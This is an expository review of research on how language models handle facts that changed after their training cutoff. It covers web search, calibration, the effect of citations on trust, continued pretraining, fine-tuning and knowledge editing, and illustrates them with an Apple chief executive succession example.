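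Training on more recent data can replace a model's old answer with a new one. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* (2025) tested this with 363 multiple-choice questions on COVID-19 treatment, each covering a recommendation that the Infectious Diseases Society of America changed between August 2021 and June 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose training data end before June 2023, did significantly worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which have later cutoffs and all scored over 90%.

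The study attributes the difference to the age of the data rather than the size of the models. That is plausible, but the models with later cutoffs were also newer and probably more capable in general. Testing the models on recommendations that had not changed would help separate the two explanations. The study reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the older models were as confident in the superseded advice as the newer ones were in the current advice.

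A later cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model can recall what happened before it. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, asked models whether citations of machine-learning papers were real or fabricated, without letting them look anything up. The last two columns show how often the models called a real paper fabricated:

| Model | Training cutoff | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
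|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 23% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or earlier (inferred) | 13% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 or earlier (inferred) | 7% | 7% |

Qwen3-235B did worst on recent papers in this table, even though its training data end nine months later than GPT-5.1's. The two Gemini models have the same cutoff but very different error rates. Kim and colleagues conclude that a recent cutoff is "necessary but insufficient" for good results on recent papers, and suspect differences in post-training matter more. Even "necessary" may be too strong, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5.4 even though Gemini's data end seven months earlier.

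The researchers describe the recent papers as falling within GPT-5.4's training period, but some conference papers from late 2025 came out after August. They also inferred the Claude models' cutoffs. According to Anthropic's help page, Opus 4.7's training data run to January 2026, so they may include many more of these papers than the table indicates. The service behind a model's name can also change. When the researchers repeated the test on the older papers four months later, Opus 4.7 called 15% of them fabricated, up from 7%.

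These errors complicate the finding that models more often decline to answer questions about new events. The models could answer "uncertain" here, but GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B did so for at most about 1% of the older citations. When the papers were recent, most of the models treated unfamiliar citations as false.

Kim and colleagues then added a note telling four models that their training data had a cutoff, and to answer "uncertain" if a paper might be newer or if they couldn't recall it. GPT-5.1 became uncertain about 94% of the recent citations, but also about 53% of the older ones, which its training data should have covered. Qwen3-235B was uncertain about nearly everything, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still called 47% of the recent real papers fabricated when it gave a verdict. Sonnet 4.6 distinguished recent from older citations most clearly, and was uncertain about 49% of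 the recent ones and 9% of the older ones.

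## Supplying facts from after the cutoff

If a fact has changed since a model's training data ended, the model can get the new information while answering, usually through web search, or its developer can change its weights. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, an early test of search with 600 questions, including some about fast-changing facts and some with false premises. The paper's method of putting Google results into the prompt did significantly better than other ways of adding search. The number and order of the results affected whether answers were correct, an early sign that finding the right page might not be enough.

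Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, took 144 questions about changing facts from FreshQA and two harder successors, InfoDeepSeek and SealQA. These are the accuracies of five of their 13 models:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
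| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |

Search helped every model, though Gemma only slightly, and the best model still got three in ten questions wrong. That share depends on the mix of questions. With search, GPT-5.4 was right on 86% of the FreshQA questions but only 55% of the SealQA questions, which were revised until leading models consistently failed them. The commercial models in the table now have successors.

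### Deciding to search

The wording of a question may not show that the answer depends on the date, so a model may not detect that it needs to search. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model based its answer on older, less protective US limits without hedging, although the EU had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024. They warn that models with search can also fail to detect this kind of question.

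Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, directly measured when models choose to search. They gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, dates they believed to be after all the models' training cutoffs, and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and only 1% of the others.

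Part of this apparent self-knowledge came from the questions' wording. About 58% of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 other questions. Each model gained a point when it searched and answered correctly, and usually lost one when it didn't search. The two models averaged 0.83–0.85 points per question on news questions with a time cue and 0.57–0.58 on those without.

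Mistral Small searched for only 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. It declined to answer 90 of the others, so it often seems to have detected that it lacked the fact but still did not search. The prompt told most of the models to search only for current information or obscure facts, which may have reduced its searches, though Grok searched far more with the same instruction. GPT-5 mini did not receive the instruction because of an error in the test software.

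The need to search may be harder to recognise when a fact has changed, because the model already has an answer. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested changed facts with 288 questions, mostly about roles and offices, phrased in the present tense with cues such as "currently". In the latest version, from August 2026, four OpenAI and Anthropic models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of them. Every answer given without a search was wrong, including 36 from GPT-5 mini, which made up about 40% of its errors.

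Products differ much more on ordinary requests. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gave several products the same 1,000 user prompts. GPT searched the web for 14% of them and Claude for 83%. These rates don't show which was better at deciding when to search, since many prompts may not have needed it.

One could instead use the model's confidence to decide whether to search. Suppose an answer found through search is right 85% of the time, and a search costs 5% of the value of a correct answer. Searching is then worthwhile whenever the chance of being right from memory is below 80%. For such decisions, *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) corrects the model's stated confidence with a curve fitted to questions with known answers. On PopQA, this reduced ECE from 0.618 to 0.029.

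Such a correction goes out of date as facts change. If a model's confidence is still 0.9 after its accuracy has fallen to 64%, it should search under the 80% rule but would not, because its confidence is above 80%. A probe for changed facts might do better. Elbadry and colleagues report that using their probe to trigger searches gave comparable accuracy at lower cost.

Searching on every question would avoid missed searches, but it would cost more money, take longer and occasionally introduce new mistakes. On Kale's separate set of older facts, search corrected 246 of GPT-5 mini's answers and turned 26 correct ones wrong.

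### From the query to the right page

A model that decides to search can still write a poor query. In an example from Kale, a model was asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO", leaving out the year, and answered with a more recent chief executive.

Two annotators classified samples of the wrong answers that models gave after searching. For GPT-5 mini's wrong answers on changed facts, they attributed 45% to the search query, 45% to outdated or otherwise poor sources, and 11% to a failure to use relevant information in the search results. In one example of the last kind, a model answered that Tokyo was the latest host of the Summer Olympics, citing a list that also included Paris.

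Kale also replaced the models' own search with a program that sent each question to Google, had the model being tested summarise the top two results, and gave it the summary. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on changed facts rose from 68% to 88%, and GPT-5's from 71% to 91%. The comparison favours this method, because Kale had chosen questions whose answers should appear in the first one or two results of a standard search. Still, the results show that the models could answer many more of these questions when given suitable text.

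According to Hu and colleagues, the main problem arises after the search has found the right page. Their software checks whether the results contain the necessary evidence, then runs the model again with only that evidence. If a model that failed with the full results now answers correctly, the software attributes the original error to distraction by the other pages. Distraction was the largest source of failure for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

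The two studies disagree partly because their questions differ. Kale's questions need a single lookup, while many of Hu and colleagues' require several facts. Kale also couldn't see the complete lists of results that the commercial search tools returned. If a model cited an outdated page, the same results may have included a better one, a case Hu and colleagues would have classed as distraction.

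### Choosing between pages that disagree

To test distraction under fixed conditions, Hu and colleagues put selected pages directly into the prompt and turned search off. GPT-5.4 mini had these results on the 144 questions:

| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only pages with the needed evidence | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages added | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% |
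| With false pages as well, web addresses visible | 43.1% |
| The same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The number and length of the added pages stayed roughly the same, so the type of page probably explains most of the decline. Outdated pages caused the smallest decline. In earlier tests with conflicting pages, the right answer was almost always on the newest one, so a model could succeed just by choosing the most recent page.

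That rule fails when the newer page is about something else. If the question is who has won a music award most often, a recent page about the *artist* with the most wins may look like an update, even though a sound engineer holds the record. The rule also fails when a website republishes an old article under a new date, which was one of the two kinds of false page in the test. The other kind was a correct page in which a language model had replaced names.

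Swapping the publication dates of correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the web addresses of correct and false pages lowered it by 23.6. Hu and colleagues object that models judge by such labels more than by content, though a careful person would also use the date and source, and may have little else to judge by if two pages differ only in a name. Two annotators checked 30 questions and could still identify the right answer in all of them.

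When page addresses were visible, having the model judge each page before answering raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. The same step lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy from 34.8% to 19.8%, so it isn't a safe default. The sample is also small, and the six-point drop from outdated pages is a difference of nine questions.

### When a page contradicts stored knowledge

A page can also conflict with what the model learned in training. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou altered facts in documents and gave the documents to models that could answer correctly without them. The models adopted the false information more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to do so when the altered value was very implausible, or when their original answer had a high token probability.

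This resistance is useful when the page is wrong, but it could also make a model less likely to use a correct page when its stored answer is out of date. A model trained on years of articles about Tim Cook's time at Apple would give his name a high probability, and might be less likely to answer "John Ternus" when given a page that names him. This is an inference from the experiment, which used false documents rather than genuine updates. A page about a planned and widely reported succession is also more believable than many of the altered documents.

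A model may already have learned the newer answer. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes an earlier test, evolveQA, in which models often gave an outdated answer in their own words but chose the current one from a list. For those facts, a retrieved page might only have to make the model favour the newer answer over the older one.

### Confidence after a search

Search clearly improves accuracy, but the evidence on calibration is mixed. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: one that answered from memory, one given instructions for using search, and one trained by reinforcement learning with search. Their accuracies on Natural Questions were 15.5%, 34.3% and 43.1%, respectively. On questions that all three got wrong, their average stated confidence was 0.88, 0.90 and 0.95.

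So the model became more confident in its errors, even though it made fewer of them. A tool that runs code had the opposite effect on maths problems, perhaps because a program's output gives clearer feedback than a web page.

ECE may well have improved with search and training, although Xuan and colleagues describe the result as worse calibration. Without search, 84.5% of answers were wrong. If the model's average confidence in the errors they compared, 0.879, was typical of all its errors, its average confidence over all answers was at least 0.74 (0.845 × 0.879), which is 0.59 above accuracy. With search and training, accuracy was 43.1%, so the gap could not exceed about 0.57 even if the model gave every answer a confidence of 1. Users would still have been less able to spot the remaining errors by looking for low confidence.

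Kale measured expected calibration error (ECE) with and without search. He reports that it rose with search in all four models and attributes the rise to overconfidence. The figures can't be right as described. With search, GPT-5 mini had an ECE of 0.27 but answered 84.6% of questions correctly, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.154. The other three models' figures have the same problem.

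A model's calibration seems to depend heavily on the pages that a search returns. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models were very well calibrated when at least one document supported the right answer, and worse when none did. *NOVA* (2026) found that even with the right passage present, adding passages that contradicted it made calibration much worse while leaving average confidence about the same. Adding irrelevant passages raised confidence. The results are compatible if a passage that lacks the answer does less harm than one that asserts a different answer.

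*TimeSeek* (2026) found that search improved forecasts in economics and sports but often had no effect or made them worse in politics and science. It also cites a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues, which found that search improved calibration on general questions. Whether search improves calibration therefore depends on the subject and the sources, and probably on the model.

A model's stated confidence can be useful for ranking its answers even when it is much too high. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested models on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers take persistent searching to find. Answers with a stated confidence of 90–94% were right at most 53% of the time. But accuracy was near zero below 70% confidence and more than twice the overall average above 95%.

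A correction to a model's confidence scores that is fitted before the model searches may not work afterwards. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) fitted a correction to answers from memory. The correction improved calibration after one and two retrievals, but after a third, the corrected scores were worse calibrated than the uncorrected ones in all three models. Developers who use such corrections should fit them to answers from each stage of retrieval.

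Xuan and colleagues tried training instead. Their reward resembles RLCR but keeps correct and wrong answers further apart. With a stated confidence of q, it pays

- 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] for a correct answer
- −β₂q² for a wrong one

Under RLCR, a correct answer with a confidence of 0 earns exactly as much as a wrong one with a confidence of 0. Here the correct answer always earns at least 1 and the wrong one at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of

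p + βp² − β(q − p)²

which is highest when q = p, so honest confidence still pays. If the two βs differ, the best stated confidence is no longer p. Across three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, training of this kind reduced ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search raised accuracy on answerable questions but also made models worse at declining unanswerable ones. The models were better at declining when the search results contained direct evidence that the question had no answer. Most searches won't find such evidence, because people rarely publish pages saying that a fact is unknown.

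### What citations do to trust

Search tools usually add citations, which let readers check an answer but may also make them less inclined to doubt it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either relevant pages, found by a Google search after the answer was written, or random links from other participants' questions.

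Average trust was 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. People hovered over a citation, which displayed its web address, for just under 10% of the answers that had citations.

Ding and colleagues state in their summary that citations raised trust even when they were random. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that citations in general raise trust. In their regression, citations added 0.39 points, but random citations carried a deduction of 0.27, leaving them an advantage of about 0.13 points over no citations. They report no test of whether this advantage differs from zero. Their only direct comparison used answers whose random citations people had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly below the answers without citations. The regression also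 treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which probably makes its results look more certain than they are.

### Training on newer text

A developer can update the weights by resuming pretraining on recent text. This risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model learned before. Each adjustment reduces the penalty on the new text, but that penalty does not account for older knowledge stored in the same weights. Pęzik and colleagues cite this risk, and the method's impracticality for large models, as reasons why major updates are rare.

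The usual protection is replay, which mixes some old text into the new. If ρ is the share of old text, training minimises

(1 − ρ) × penalty on new text + ρ × penalty on old text

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, found that modest replay, with a suitable schedule for the size of the adjustments, could match retraining from scratch on all the data. They needed more replay when the new text differed more from the old. *TiC-LM* (2025) tested replay on more than a hundred successive collections of web pages. Replay came close to matching retraining with much less computation, but the best amount varied by subject, and fast-changing subjects needed less.

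That variation makes sense because replay preserves outdated facts as well as useful ones. Old articles that name Tim Cook as chief executive help the model retain Apple's history, but they also reinforce the old answer to the question of who runs Apple now. Cheng and colleagues found the same competition between old and new information in ordinary pretraining, where old copies of Wikipedia outweighed the latest one.

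### Fine-tuning on new facts

Supervised finetuning on a few thousand questions and answers takes much less compute than pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sampled answers from a model to find out which facts it could already state correctly, then trained it on different mixtures of those facts and new ones. It learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had previously gotten right.

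A plausible explanation is that when the training answer is a name the weights don't support, the model learns the fact but also learns to state names without support, and it may do the same for other questions. Stopping training early reduced the damage because the model had by then learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, so it had also learned few of the new facts.

Later work supports the concern. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?* (2025), Pletenev and colleagues trained a small set of weights added to Llama 3.1 8B and left the original weights unchanged. Training on a mix of known and new facts gave the best results, but scores on other question sets still fell. The model also declined fewer questions after training, so a reader would have lost one of the few signs that it didn't know an answer.

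*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia et al., 2023) compared fine-tuning with retrieval, including on events after the models' cutoffs, and found that retrieval did better. Fine-tuning improved when the training text stated each fact in many different ways, which suggests that one sentence about a new chief executive would not be enough to teach a model the change.

### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing tries to change one fact and leave everything else alone. In ROME, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, a matrix W in one layer acts as a memory. It receives a list of numbers k that represents the subject, such as Apple, and produces another list, v, that carries information about it. The method first finds a list v* that makes the model complete "The chief executive of Apple is" with the new name. It then changes the matrix to

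W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*]

where k* represents Apple in that sentence and C summarises the lists that other text produces. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For subjects whose lists are very different from Apple's, the output should change little.

The formula changes the response to one subject but has no step for deriving what else must now be true. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) tested about 5,000 edits, along with facts that should change as a result. Editing methods often failed to update these facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt, which is close to what retrieval does, worked better. *MQuAKE* (2023) found a similar failure on multi-step questions, even when the edited model gave the new fact correctly.

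Newer methods are designed to let developers make many edits without ruining the model. *AlphaEdit* (2025) restricts each change in the model's weights to directions that should leave a sample of existing knowledge untouched. But tests may have overstated how often edited models give the new fact, even when asked for it directly. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that many tests supplied parts of the correct answer while scoring the model. When models had to write the whole answer, success fell from about 96% to about 38%.

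### One change of chief executive

Suppose a model has data up to January 2026 and someone wants it to know that John Ternus now runs Apple. A developer could fine-tune it on many versions of the sentence "John Ternus is the chief executive of Apple", or edit that one fact, or leave the weights alone and provide search. The entries below are what the studies would lead one to expect in October 2026, not results from a test:

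| Question | Search | Fine-tuning | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Apple's chief executive? | Updated, if the model searches and trusts a recent page | Updated | Usually updated |
| Which company does John Ternus run? | Updated | Unreliable unless the examples also start from Ternus | Unreliable |
| When was Apple's chief executive born? | Updated, if the model looks up Ternus | Unreliable | Often still Cook's birthday |
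| Who was chief executive in 2025? | Stays correct | May wrongly become Ternus | May wrongly become Ternus |
| Who took over Ternus's old job? | Updated after another search | Still missing | Still missing |

The second row reflects *The Reversal Curse* (2023), in which Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that started from B. To answer the birthday question, a model needs to combine the new name with something it learned earlier. Writing out its reasoning could help, because once it has written "John Ternus" it can try to recall his birthday rather than Cook's.

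Continued pretraining on a large amount of recent news would cover more of the table, since articles about the succession mention both men, the date and the other appointments. But it would take far more compute than an edit, and the model would be out of date again after the next change.

Changing the weights also changes the model's confidence. ROME sets v* to make the new name highly probable, so a high token probability for "John Ternus" mainly shows that the edit worked. Meng and colleagues tested ROME largely on false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If a developer entered the wrong successor, the edited model could give that name just as high a probability.
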